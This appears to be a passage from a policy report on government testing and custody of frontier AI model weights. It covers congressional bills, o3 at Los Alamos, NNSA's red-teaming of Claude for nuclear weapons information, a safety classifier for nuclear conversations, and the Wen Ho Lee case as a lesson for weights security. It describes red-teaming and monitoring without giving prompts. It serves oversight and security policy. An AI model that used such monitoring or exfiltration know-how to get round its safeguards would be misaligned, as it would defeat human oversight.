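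DOE's computers are a weaker argument for giving it access. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough to evaluate frontier models. Kimi K3 would fit in the memory of about 20 chips with 80 gigabytes each, although retraining it would take many more. Commerce could buy a few hundred chips without needing a national laboratory's supercomputer, but securing them would be the expensive part.

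DOE's expertise also covers only part of what S. 2938 would have it judge. Weapons physicists have no special insight into whether a model is eroding civil liberties or damaging the labour market. A recent law also limits how the most tightly guarded laboratories may spend their own budgets. Under the U.S. Code's *Appropriate scoping of artificial intelligence research within the administration*, the NNSA may spend its AI money only on its nuclear security missions. According to the summary of *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 3117* in AGORA, a database of AI laws, outside national security AI programs may use NNSA resources if they pay the full cost and don't interfere with nuclear work. The ATOMIC Act fits easily within those limits. A general evaluation program under S. 2938 would have to pay the full cost of its work at Los Alamos, Livermore or Sandia,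 and the bill provides no money for this.

There is also a security argument against hosting weights at the laboratories. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that placing frontier AI development next to nuclear work creates "grey zones", where spies who broke in to steal commercial AI might also obtain intelligence about nuclear-related capabilities. On this view, the weights would make a laboratory a more attractive target and put more than the developer's secrets at risk. The paper is about AI development, so its warning applies less directly to a few stored copies used for testing. Separate networks would reduce the danger, though the laboratories' record would need to be checked to see whether they keep their networks properly separate.

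The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the Commerce Department, already does some of this work, testing models under voluntary agreements with developers. The Federation of American Scientists credits it with rigorous evaluations and good standing with industry, but puts its mid-2025 budget at $10 million a year, about a tenth of its British counterpart's. The memo proposes a much larger version, called CAISI+, with 80 to 150 technical staff. It would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run.

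This proposal deals most directly with custody. The memo argues that certain evaluations need full access to a model's weights, which requires hosting the model and brings a risk of theft. It therefore recommends an air-gapped facility built to SL5, the top of RAND's five-level security scale, meant to withstand the most capable states. Less sensitive evaluations could use the national laboratories' computers. Construction of the secure facility would begin 12 to 18 months into the plan. Until then, even this plan for Commerce would depend on the laboratories, because CAISI+ would borrow classified computing from DOE.

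The memo's claim that these evaluations require hosting is open to doubt because it doesn't address white-box access on the developer's own servers. The argument is stronger for tests that combine a model with classified data, such as evaluations of nuclear weapons design.

In a second memo, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, the Federation proposes that Commerce sponsor a new laboratory as a federally funded research and development center, which a contractor runs for a government agency. The main reason is hiring. New PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the pay cap for most government workers, and senior researchers receive five times the cap or more. A contractor-run laboratory could pay more than an agency can and offer researchers freedom to publish. Recent centers of this kind have taken about 18 months to set up, according to the memo.

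That is a good argument for a contractor-run laboratory over an expanded CAISI, but a weak one for Commerce over DOE, because DOE's Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley laboratories are already run by contractors. The memo objects that their AI work aims at scientific discovery rather than model evaluation. Their staff do have different expertise as a result, though Congress or DOE could change the laboratories' assignment. Freedom to publish would be harder to preserve in a laboratory that kept closed weights on a classified network, whichever department sponsored it. The Federation's memo does not propose that the new laboratory hold companies' weights.

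Several of the 2026 proposals in Congress favour Commerce. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act that would formally establish CAISI within Commerce, according to Obernolte's office. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the draft would also have NIST and DOE set up AI security testbeds with federal laboratories and private companies, and have the Government Accountability Office audit the security of model weights. In July they introduced one part of the draft as a separate bill, which would require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Cantwell also cosponsored a Senate bill to write CAISI into law and have it develop voluntary testing standards.

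S. 2938 is before the committee where Cantwell, who has a rival plan, is the senior Democrat. Her plan has no legislative text yet, and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, is working on an AI bill without her.

DOE has a much stronger case than CAISI for running tests that need classified nuclear knowledge. For other tests, such as finding hidden objectives or measuring how well a model hacks, nothing in these proposals shows that a nuclear laboratory would do better than an adequately funded CAISI.

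### Which proposals need a copy?

The proposals differ more over access to weights than their similar language about testing suggests.

| Proposal | Who would do the testing | Would a copy of the weights have to leave the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy AI Act (2024) | DOE and its laboratories | No |
| S. 2938 (2025) | New DOE program | Yes, if the Secretary requests one |
| Blackburn draft (March 2026) | New DOE program | Probably as in S. 2938 |
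| ATOMIC Act (July 2026) | NNSA, through the national laboratories | Left open: developers owe "secure access" |
| CAISI+ | Expanded centre in Commerce | Yes, for some evaluations |
| National AI Laboratory | New laboratory sponsored by Commerce | Left open |
| Great American AI Act draft (2026) | Testbeds run by NIST and DOE with partners | Left open |
| Cantwell framework (October 2026) | Government and third-party testers, under NIST standards | Left open |

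None of these proposals would require every developer to routinely deposit its weights with the government. S. 2938 comes closest, because it explicitly covers weights and penalizes developers that refuse to provide them. The Federation of American Scientists also wants copies, but only if Commerce can build a secure enough cluster in time. Otherwise, the Federation concludes in its memo, CAISI+ could not host model internals without unacceptable risks of theft and would be less able to evaluate the most advanced models. S. 2938 has no such condition, so the Secretary could request a company's weights as soon as the program opened and keep them wherever DOE had room at the time.

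## Which closed models have the laboratories already been given?

Developers have already put closed models on classified systems for DOE without any law requiring it. OpenAI delivered the weights of its o3 model to Los Alamos in 2025, and the laboratory runs them on its own supercomputer. Anthropic began letting NNSA test its Claude models in 2024, in a top-secret environment that it prepared with help from Amazon. Different parties hold the weights in the two arrangements, and the companies and DOE have not published most of the terms. There is no public evidence in either case that outside scientists examined the model's internals.

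### OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos

Venado, the Los Alamos supercomputer that runs o3, has 2,560 Nvidia chips suited to both AI and simulation. The laboratory opened it in April 2024 and for the first year used it to research subjects such as new materials, disease treatment and the power grid.

On 30 January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would work with Microsoft to put "o1 or another o-series model" on the Venado supercomputer (*Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, 2025). The o-series were OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The same day, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would move Venado to a classified network, where scientists from Lawrence Livermore and Sandia would share it. OpenAI agreed to support the laboratories' nuclear security work, but with a "careful and selective review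 of use cases" and safety advice from OpenAI researchers with security clearances. OpenAI did not say whether it could veto a classified project.

In May 2025, an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos with armed guards and locked metal briefcases that held the weights of o3. The journalist Joshua Keating, who visited the laboratory in January 2026, described the delivery that April in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Carrying the weights by hand was sensible, because the file fits on a portable drive and nobody could intercept it over a network. The guards protected the model only on the journey, and its safety since then has depended on who can get at the supercomputer.

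Los Alamos most likely began moving Venado to the classified network around the start of May 2025, then announced the move or opened the machine to weapons research in August. Vox dates the move itself to August. But on 1 May, in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025), Mark Chadwick, an associate director of the laboratory, said the move "happened quickly" because AI was advancing so fast. The accompanying article described the move as still under way. On 28 August the laboratory announced that Venado was running o3 after changing networks "earlier this year", which suggests the change happened before that month.

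The date of the move matters because o3 arrived in May. If Vox is right, a copy of one of the best models of its time may have spent about three months on a machine outside the classified network. If the move was nearly finished by May, the weights went almost directly into classified storage. Los Alamos could settle this by publishing the date.

Scientists at the three NNSA laboratories use the model from their desktop computers, much as the public uses ChatGPT. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand was immediately overwhelming and that people had become dependent on the tool surprisingly fast. Officials did not let Vox's reporter query the model, but they described uses such as analysing data from past nuclear tests and looking for explosives that are safer to handle or cheaper to make.

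Los Alamos runs the hardware, so some of its system administrators can presumably reach the storage that holds the weights. Neither Los Alamos nor OpenAI has disclosed whether OpenAI encrypted the file so that only approved software can load it, how many people have administrator access, whether OpenAI's cleared staff can log in, or what part Microsoft plays. A user at a chat window almost certainly can't download the weights, but beyond that, outsiders can't judge how hard the file would be to copy.

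### Using o3 and studying it

Nearly all the publicly described work on Venado uses the model as a tool. A shortage of computing is unlikely to be the reason. Venado has five times as many chips as the upper end of the range given as enough to evaluate frontier models in a memo from the Federation of American Scientists. The laboratory's staff also know how to build and train models. Los Alamos National Laboratory reported that one team used Venado to train a model with three billion weights to predict how steel, shale and other materials break. Scientists who can do that could probably learn to read o3's activations or retrain it if their agreement with OpenAI allowed it.

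Keating wrote in Vox that the results of more than 1,000 American nuclear tests are "now training data for artificial intelligence". This is weak evidence that Los Alamos has retrained OpenAI's o3 on weapons data, which would require access to the weights. The sentence doesn't name o3, and the laboratory also trains its own models. If anyone had retrained o3 on classified test results, the new weights might well be classified too, because a model can reproduce parts of its training data. OpenAI would then have trouble getting its model back.

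The laboratory's list of uses for Venado also includes "ensuring effective guardrails against biological threats". The laboratory did not elaborate, and the phrase could equally mean testing whether an AI model's safeguards hold, which would count as studying the model, or doing biological research with the model's help.

Los Alamos seems to have received o3 within weeks of its public release, but OpenAI had already released o3's successor, GPT-5, by the time the laboratory announced that o3 was running. API customers get each new model when the developer puts it on its servers, while a laboratory with a copy on an isolated machine needs another delivery, and it isn't clear that Los Alamos has had one. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025), published that December, mentions "advanced reasoning models" on Venado without naming them. OpenAI had just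 signed a memorandum with DOE that provided for sharing information and discussing later agreements on particular projects, but did not commit the company to deliver anything.

If o3 is still the model on Venado, a thief would now gain little from stealing it, because anyone can download better open-weight models. A year and a half without incident at Los Alamos would therefore be only weak evidence that a developer's newest model would be safe there. The first few months are more relevant, because the copy was then well worth stealing, but no one has published anything about how Los Alamos guarded it during that time.

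Los Alamos plans to run larger models on newer machines. Moving Venado to the classified network cut off some open research projects. Vox gave this as one big reason for two new supercomputers, Mission and Vision. Mission is for weapons work, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) expects it to run weapon simulations and "frontier-scale AI models". Vision is for less sensitive science. Vox reported that both would start up in the summer of 2026, but this was too early. AIP, the American Institute of Physics, gives 2027 for both. *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the laboratory was only expecting the first server with the new processor, for a test bed. None of these plans names a developer whose closed model Mission would run.

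### Claude in a top-secret environment

NNSA's work with Anthropic began in April 2024, when the agency's specialists started red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, trying to get it to reveal information that would help someone build a nuclear weapon. Anthropic made this public that November, in Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. By then the pilot had moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025. Anthropic believed that this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment. In October, President Biden had told DOE and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings, where weapons specialists can ask follow-up questions that are themselves secret.

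Amazon, rather than a laboratory, probably ran the machines that hosted Claude. Axios reported that Anthropic drew on its partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use, and Amazon rents classified computing to federal agencies. If so, Amazon was the custodian of the weights, and NNSA's testers could query Claude but not copy it. Neither company has described who else had access to the weights. Anthropic also hasn't disclosed whether the testers used the customer version or one with its refusals removed. If they used the customer version, its refusals may have kept them from seeing some of Claude's knowledge.

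Red-teaming a model requires only its outputs, and Anthropic and NNSA have published nothing to suggest that the testers read activations, computed gradients or retrained Claude. This may not have limited the testers much, since judging whether an answer would help a bomb-maker depends more on weapons expertise than on access to the model's internals.

Because the subject is sensitive, Anthropic did not disclose what the testers found, so the public can't tell whether Claude ever produced anything dangerous. The company told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests.

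### The nuclear classifier

The best-documented product of this work is a classifier that sorts conversations with Claude about nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones. In August 2025, Anthropic described building it with NNSA and the DOE laboratories. After a year of red-teaming, NNSA wrote a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development rather than energy, medicine or policy. NNSA kept the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it and use it to build the classifier.

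NNSA could not share classified material, and Anthropic did not want to share its customers' conversations, so they then tested the classifier on artificial prompts. Anthropic generated these from NNSA's example prompts, making some worrying and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier. NNSA checked that the scores matched the right labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier in response and repeated the process. A company spokesperson said the test set had more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

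The classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Anthropic's description doesn't give the share of worrying prompts in the test set, but these figures imply it was about 73%. Every error was a missed worrying prompt, so the 3.8% of all prompts that the classifier got wrong are the same prompts as the 5.2% of worrying prompts that it missed, and 3.8 divided by 5.2 is about 0.73. In a set of 300, that is about 220 worrying prompts, of which the classifier missed about 11, and only about 80 harmless ones.

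Eighty harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged almost 4% of harmless conversations would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of the 80. The false-alarm rate matters because nearly everyone who asks Claude about nuclear subjects has an innocent reason. If one nuclear conversation in 1,000 is a real attempt to get help with a weapon, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the others, then in 100,000 conversations it would catch about 95 of the 100 real attempts and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

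When Anthropic tried the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic, it wrongly flagged conversations about Middle East news, because events there had put nuclear weapons in the headlines. A second step, in which an AI system summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. Anthropic also reported that the classifier caught the company's own red-teamers, who had not been told it was running. That is a fair check that the tool works in practice, but the red-teamers' prompts were deliberately alarming, much like the artificial ones. Anthropic did not publish a detection or false-alarm rate for real traffic.

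Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, called Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon a "magic trick" and "security theater". Khlaaf argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never saw nuclear secrets, it can't reveal any and the classifier is unnecessary. This is a good objection to any suggestion that Claude was about to leak classified designs, but a weaker one to the classifier as a whole, because a model might still help someone find and combine public information. A warning that a user is trying to build a weapon is also useful, even if the model's answers are not. Outsiders can't settle the argument because the tests that bear directly on how much Claude knew are unpublished.

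Anthropic built the classifier and runs it on its own traffic. NNSA contributed knowledge rather than research on the weights, so no laboratory needed a copy for that part of the work. But NNSA's list of warning signs drew on its classified red-teaming, which required Anthropic to let a copy of Claude run outside its commercial servers. A company that wanted a similar tool for another secret subject would probably need to do the same.

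### Changes in 2026

Most laboratory staff who use Claude use it as a commercial service, and buying that service does not make a laboratory the custodian of the model's weights. In July 2025 Anthropic announced that Lawrence Livermore would offer Claude for Enterprise, Anthropic's product for large organisations, to all of the laboratory's roughly 10,000 staff. Lawrence Berkeley used Claude too, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026).

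In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months, after the company refused to drop its limits on how the Pentagon could use Claude. An NNSA spokesperson told the trade publication Exchange Monitor that DOE was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (Salem 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). DOE did not respond when FedScoop asked about its plans to phase out Claude. A judge then blocked the ban, and in April agencies began telling employees that they could log in again (Swift 2026, *Federal workers can log back in to Anthropic's Claude following US injunction*). In September agencies still differed in how they treated the company (FedScoop 2026, *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues*). DOE has not made the result of its review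 public.

The laboratory or Anthropic can end a subscription like Livermore's by closing the accounts. An arrangement that involves a copy of the weights is harder to end, because someone has to delete the file and any backups, and the developer has to trust the custodian's word or send a cleared employee to check. It isn't public whether the copies of Claude that NNSA tested still exist, or who would have to delete them.

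The classified cloud that NNSA launched with Amazon in June 2026 could hold the next closed models the laboratories receive. According to NNSA, it will host the agency's first work under the Genesis Mission, a DOE program to speed up scientific research with AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed agreements with DOE under that program, so either could plausibly supply a model. But NNSA hasn't named a model, and it hasn't published who will administer the machines, what software will control access to files, or whether scientists could do more with a model than query it.

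Because the cloud links NNSA's sites, a developer could install a model once instead of sending briefcases to each site. There would be fewer copies to guard, but many more people could reach the system that held them.

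## What did the Wen Ho Lee case reveal about security at Los Alamos?

Los Alamos lost control of valuable computer files long before it received o3. In the 1990s Wen Ho Lee, a scientist in its weapons design division, moved classified programs for simulating nuclear explosions to an unclassified network and copied them onto portable tapes. The laboratory's monitoring system flagged his transfers in 1993, but the FBI discovered them only in 1999, while investigating Lee in a separate matter. In 2000 he pleaded guilty to one felony count of unlawfully retaining national defence information.

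The FBI had suspected Lee of spying for China, but prosecutors never charged him with espionage. The government has never publicly established how China obtained the warhead information that prompted the investigation.

### The W-88 inquiry

In 1995 a Chinese national gave the US government a cache of Chinese documents. One of them, dated 1988, included details of the W-88, the warhead on Trident submarine missiles and then the most modern in the American arsenal. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001), the CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had directed the person who delivered the cache. Analysts still agreed that the documents contained real American design information.

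American scientists had also noticed that China's nuclear weapons improved quickly in the early 1990s. The theft was one possible explanation, but China could have made the progress itself and still have stolen some secrets. If theft explained the progress, investigators should look for someone who had handed over the whole W-88 design. If it didn't, the secrets could have leaked in pieces, from several people and places.

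DOE investigators, working with an FBI agent, adopted the theft explanation. In May 1996, in an inquiry code-named Kindred Spirit, they named Lee and his wife Sylvia, who had also worked at Los Alamos, as "the most logical suspects". They had some grounds for suspecting Lee. He had access to W-88 information and had twice visited the Beijing institute that designs China's nuclear weapons, though the laboratory had approved both trips. In 1982 an FBI wiretap had recorded him calling a former Livermore scientist suspected of passing secrets to China, and Lee then denied making the call. In 1994 the FBI learned that he knew a leading Chinese weapons scientist whom he had never reported meeting, and that he had allegedly helped Chinese scientists with computer codes.

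The inquiry's report said that other suspects had not been excluded and urged the FBI to take over. The FBI instead concentrated almost entirely on the Lees, although its Albuquerque office later found that about 250 people a year had access to the W-88 information.

Federal prosecutor Randy Bellows led a review of the investigation, and the government published his review with a full chapter blacked out. The Justice Department's *The Bellows Report* (2000) found that DOE staff had significantly misrepresented the basis for the case to the FBI. DOE's panel of scientists had judged only that China had obtained a limited amount of classified weapons data. The Senate Judiciary Committee criticized DOE less and blamed the FBI. It argued that China's possession of the secrets justified an investigation, even if they didn't explain its weapons progress. The committee was right about that, but its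 argument doesn't justify an investigation of one couple. In September 1999 the government quietly began a broader search for the source.

### How the files left the classified network

Los Alamos divided its computers into colour-coded partitions. Staff did classified work in the red partition, which required a Q clearance, and unclassified work in the green one, which required none. A scientist was allowed to move a file from red to green if it held nothing classified. The system stopped people in the green partition from opening red files, but it relied on whoever moved a file to check its contents and mark it unclassified.

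According to the federal grand jury's *Indictment*, Lee marked classified files as unclassified, moved them from the secure red partition to the unsecured green one, and usually deleted the re-marked copies left on the red side. In 1993 and 1994 he put together 19 archives and copied most of them onto nine tapes. In 1997 he made a tenth tape directly from the classified system, containing the latest version of a program for designing the first stage of a thermonuclear weapon. Route Fifty's *Data from classified system fuels legal debate in Wen Ho Lee case* (2000) reported that his lawyers didn't dispute that he had moved data from the secure system to the unsecured one.

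Lee moved at least 806 megabytes of files to an open network. The files included data from more than 1,000 nuclear tests, according to a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing record. The network was connected to the internet, so a hacker anywhere might have reached the files, though no public evidence shows that one did.

The laboratory's monitoring system, called NADIR, built a profile of each scientist's normal computer use and flagged departures from it. It flagged Lee in 1993, but it was also flagging about 180 users a week. DOE attributed this partly to many scientists transferring data during a change of computer systems. A DOE official who knew of Lee's unusual activity told neither the department's counterintelligence staff nor the FBI. The system flagged him again in 1997, when he was the main suspect in an espionage investigation, and the FBI didn't hear of it until April 1999.

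The FBI also missed simpler ways to find the files. In 1996 it asked a DOE counterintelligence official for access to Lee's computer. Lee had signed a form consenting to monitoring the year before, but the official didn't find it, and FBI lawyers decided that agents needed a surveillance warrant. In August 1997 Justice Department lawyers declined to send the warrant application to the court. The Justice Department review later concluded that the application had shown probable cause, despite repeating DOE's misrepresentations, and that the FBI could have searched Lee's computer files at any time from 1996 to 1998.

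Lee kept his access to secrets while the FBI investigated him. The FBI wanted this at first, to avoid alerting him. In August 1997 its director, Louis Freeh, told DOE that the investigation was no longer a reason to leave Lee in place, but DOE did nothing for 16 months. Lee could still enter a vault of 50,000 classified documents. Laboratory computer managers had also installed a tape drive on his classified machine in the mid-1990s, which made copying easier.

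DOE finally suspended Lee's access on 23 December 1998, after a contractor gave him a polygraph test and reported that he had passed. FBI specialists later judged that he had failed or that the result was inconclusive, but by then the FBI had nearly closed the case. Lee later told investigators that the tapes were in his office that day. He tried to get back into the division that evening and again at 3:31 the next morning, and had made almost twenty attempts by 10 February. He did get in, sometimes by walking in behind colleagues. The computer help desk restored his account when he asked. He then deleted more than 360 files from the open network, including the 19 archives, and later said he had destroyed the tapes.

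### The prosecution

On 7 March 1999, an FBI agent interviewing Lee reminded him that the government had electrocuted Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, who were convicted of passing nuclear secrets to the Soviet Union. Los Alamos fired Lee the next day, as newspapers reported on the suspected theft. Two weeks later, investigators found a list of the transferred files in a notebook in his office.

On 10 December Lee was arrested on 59 counts of mishandling classified information. Some counts alleged that he had intended to injure the United States or help a foreign country, but none alleged that he had given anything to one. The judge, James Parker, noted that the government offered only circumstantial evidence of his intent.

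The indictment described ten tapes with classified files and listed seven as missing. Route Fifty later reported, citing court documents, that there were 15 tapes, of which six were found and nine were missing. Only three of the six recovered tapes had held classified files, and those three plus the seven listed as missing make up the indictment's ten. The other two missing tapes may have been duplicates. In a *Statement for the Record* after the plea, Freeh said that Lee had made further copies of some or all of the tapes.

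At the bail hearing, a senior Los Alamos weapons official testified that the files could "change the global strategic balance" in the wrong hands. Parker refused bail, and Lee spent 278 days in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. His family could visit for one hour a week. Until July 2000 he wore restraints even when exercising.

In August 2000 defence experts told Parker that the files were much less sensitive. One of them, weapons scientist John Richter, testified that 99% of the information was unclassified. Government witnesses conceded that the files were classified as Secret, not Top Secret, and that staff could lawfully send such material by registered mail. Richter later told senators that his figure applied to the programs, not to the data on materials, but he still thought losing the tapes would be "marginally harmful, at worst". Other experts thought a country with some nuclear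 experience could use the files to improve its bombs.

The two sides even disagreed about whether the files Lee took were classified. The Congressional Research Service's *China* describes the information as not classified at the time, while the indictment assigns each archive a classification. The disagreement arose partly from the label "Protect as Restricted Data", which Los Alamos used for large volumes of computer output that staff could not readily sort into classified and unclassified. The label set rules for handling a file but did not establish whether its contents were classified.

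Parker ordered Lee's release on 24 August, but an appeals court blocked the order. On 13 September Lee pleaded guilty to one count, and Parker sentenced him to time served. In return, Lee promised to explain what had happened to the tapes. By then the lead FBI agent had corrected some of his earlier testimony, and Freeh said the government also wanted to avoid discussing nuclear secrets at a trial.

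Parker told Lee that he had been "terribly wronged" by his detention and apologised for ordering it, saying the executive branch had led him astray. The apology did not clear Lee of mishandling the files. In 2006 Lee settled a lawsuit over officials' leaks to the press that he was under investigation as a spy. The government paid $895,000 for his legal fees and related taxes, and five news organisations paid $750,000, according to CBS News' *News Firms Settle With Wen Ho Lee*.

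### The charge of ethnic profiling

Lee was born in Taiwan and became an American citizen in 1974. In June 2000 his lawyers argued that the government had singled him out because he was ethnic Chinese. Their main witness, former laboratory counterintelligence chief Robert Vrooman, said in a sworn statement that DOE had ignored white scientists with similar backgrounds and foreign contacts. The lawyers also cited an affidavit used to get a warrant for Lee's home, in which FBI agent Michael Lowe wrote that Chinese intelligence "virtually always" targets overseas ethnic Chinese.

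The Senate Judiciary Committee rejected the charge of racial bias. It argued that the affidavit described whom China tries to recruit, and did not claim that Chinese Americans were more likely to agree. DOE's inquiry had also listed white suspects, and Vrooman could not point to any document supporting his account. He also had a motive to blame others, because he had been disciplined for his part in leaving Lee's access in place. The Justice Department review found the allegations of racial bias "without merit", and DOE's inspector general found no support for concerns about unfair treatment in the security processes it examined.

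These replies show that the FBI had reasons to investigate Lee that were unrelated to his ancestry, but they are less convincing on why it investigated so few other people. The presence of white suspects on DOE's list doesn't answer Vrooman's complaint about the FBI, which didn't open investigations of the others on the list until much later. Lowe's reasoning would also lead an unprejudiced agent to find a Chinese American scientist more suspicious than a white colleague with an identical record. No court ruled on the accusation, because the government agreed to the plea shortly before it was due to give Parker related documents.

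### The Cox and Rudman reports and the founding of NNSA

Two reports on Chinese espionage and laboratory security came out while prosecutors were still deciding whether to charge Lee. In May 1999 a House committee chaired by Representative Christopher Cox released its public report, which claimed that China had stolen classified information on every long-range nuclear missile the United States then deployed. China called the allegations groundless and said it had developed the technology itself. A U.S. intelligence assessment released earlier was more cautious than the Cox report.

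President Clinton asked the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1999) to examine security at the weapons laboratories, and a panel led by former senator Warren Rudman reported in June in *Science at its Best, Security at its Worst*. The panel had no mandate to decide whether anyone had committed espionage. According to Nextgov's *Cybersecurity holes persist at DOE labs, study finds* (1999), the panel found that the laboratories' computer networks were still "riddled with vulnerabilities" after the scandal and that middle managers were carrying on as usual.

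The laboratories' scientists resented control from Washington, and DOE officials resented the laboratories' independence. According to Government Executive's *The Science of Secrets* (1999), the laboratories had committed security lapses, but DOE headquarters had ignored warnings about them for more than a decade, and Rudman's panel criticised federal officials more harshly than the laboratories. The panel wanted a partly or fully independent agency to run the nuclear weapons work. Energy Secretary Bill Richardson had threatened to recommend a veto of legislation on the subject, but AIP noted that the panel's report changed the debate. Congress created NNSA that autumn as a semi-autonomous agency within DOE, and it began work on 1 March 2000.

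The National Nuclear Security Administration, which now tests Claude for nuclear risks, was created largely because of doubts about whether DOE could keep secrets. Its creation changed who managed the weapons laboratories, but that change alone would not have stopped Lee from marking a secret file as unclassified. Los Alamos went on to have several more security lapses. In one, it lost track of two hard drives containing nuclear secrets within months of the agency's founding, though that was too early to be a fair test of the new agency.

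A later National Research Council review found that intrusive oversight prompted by past security and safety problems had caused a "breakdown of trust" between NNSA and its laboratories, according to Lab Manager's *Report Strained Relations Between NNSA and National Security Laboratories Threatens Quality*. Researchers who altered and retrained a closed model could expect similar friction, since they would probably need many approvals to move files.

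Congress addressed the investigation's failures more directly in a 2000 law. It requires the FBI to notify the affected agency in writing when it opens a full espionage investigation, and the attorney general to explain in writing any refusal to seek a surveillance warrant.

### What the case implies for model weights

Most people who use o3 at Los Alamos can presumably only query it. The machine's administrators, and any researchers allowed to work on the weights directly, are in a position like Lee's. If they could also decide which files may leave the classified network, one of them could do what Lee did. A second person or an automatic check should therefore approve every transfer.

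Reviewers would struggle to tell a model's weights from the output of a physics simulation, because both are large blocks of numbers. Someone could rename or encrypt the file to make it look like ordinary results. Los Alamos already had trouble classifying masses of numbers in the 1990s, as the label "Protect as Restricted Data" shows. Researchers studying a model would also have honest reasons to take out large sets of activations or the results of retraining. It would be safer to keep the weights behind an interface that never releases the file, as RAND recommends, than to rely on reviewers to recognise it.

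The case also showed that a laboratory needs to follow up its alarms and cut off a suspect's access completely. The monitoring system worked as designed when it flagged Lee, but staff received too many alerts, and no one compared them with the list of people under investigation. Officials then suspended Lee's access without searching his office or telling the help desk to keep his account closed. A custodian of weights could avoid these mistakes fairly cheaply.

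The W-88 inquiry also suggests how officials might misread a rival's progress. If a Chinese company released a model that closely matched a closed American one, they might conclude that a spy had stolen the weights, much as DOE connected China's better warheads to theft. But the company might have caught up by itself, trained its model on the American model's answers, or stolen the weights from the developer or a cloud provider. Investigators who assumed that a laboratory was the source could spend years on an innocent scientist while the real leak continued. They would do better to start with a record of who had read each copy of the weights, when, and from which machine. Laboratories would need to preserve that record, unlike the 1994 Los Alamos logs, which had gone missing by the time anyone asked for them.

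Clearance rules already make it hard for a laboratory to recruit the many AI researchers who come from China, and suspicion based on ancestry would make it harder. Congress's later concern about foreign talent-recruitment programs has added to the problem.

The comparison is weaker on file size, because Kimi K3's weights are about 1,900 times as large as the files Lee moved and would fill more than 10,000 of his tapes. But the weights now fit on one portable drive, so their size mainly makes theft over a network harder. Even a network transfer of terabytes may not stand out at a laboratory that runs large simulations every day.

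Computer controls have also changed since Lee copied the files. NADIR was new in 1993, and until 1995 Los Alamos kept classified and unclassified files in a single storage system that spanned the partitions. The lab then split them onto separate networks. Lee made his last tape two years after the split, using a drive attached to the classified side, so separate networks did not protect files from someone who could plug in storage. The ban on USB drives in the strictest facilities would block that route only if everyone obeyed it.

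The case is also a poor guide to how quickly a custodian of model weights must notice a theft. Los Alamos took more than five years to discover Lee's first transfers, but the discovery still mattered because warhead designs stay dangerous for decades. A stolen model may lose most of its advantage within months, so a custodian that took even a year to notice could be too late to prevent most of the harm.

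## What has Congress found about foreign talent-recruitment programs at the laboratories?

Congressional investigators have found members of Chinese talent-recruitment programs on the staff of the national laboratories. Such programs pay scientists abroad to bring their expertise or research home. Congress has paid more attention to foreign governments hiring scientists since the case of Wen Ho Lee, a scientist who officials feared had given files to a foreign government. Most of what the investigators documented involves unclassified research, so it matters more for weights kept at an open-science laboratory than for weights on a classified network, although some of it applies to both.

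### What the programs asked of scientists

The best-known talent-recruitment program is Thousand Talents, which China launched in 2008. Strider Technologies' *The Los Alamos Club* (2022) reports that each member received one million yuan, or about $155,000, plus a research subsidy of $465,000 to $775,000. Strider counts more than 470 Chinese talent programs, some run by cities or single institutions. In 2019 China folded Thousand Talents into a plan with a different name, so an American rule that banned only Thousand Talents would quickly have become outdated.

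In November 2019 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Threats to the U.S. Research Enterprise*, which examined contracts that program members had signed with Chinese institutions. Some contracts bound members to secrecy and let them end the contract only with the Chinese side's permission. Some encouraged them to set up "shadow labs" in China that duplicated their American research. The subcommittee concluded that these terms gave scientists a reason to lie when they applied for American grants. A second post abroad is not unusual in science and need not do any harm, but secrecy prevents a laboratory from judging whether the post creates a conflict of interest.

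Members may also have to recruit others. According to Strider, their contracts typically require them to host and train visiting scholars and postdoctoral researchers from China, often without their employer's knowledge. In 2017 someone advertised a postdoctoral post at Los Alamos' nanotechnology center under the name of a permanent staff member. The Chinese version of the advertisement, but not the English one, asked for people on a Chinese government scheme whose participants must return home afterwards.

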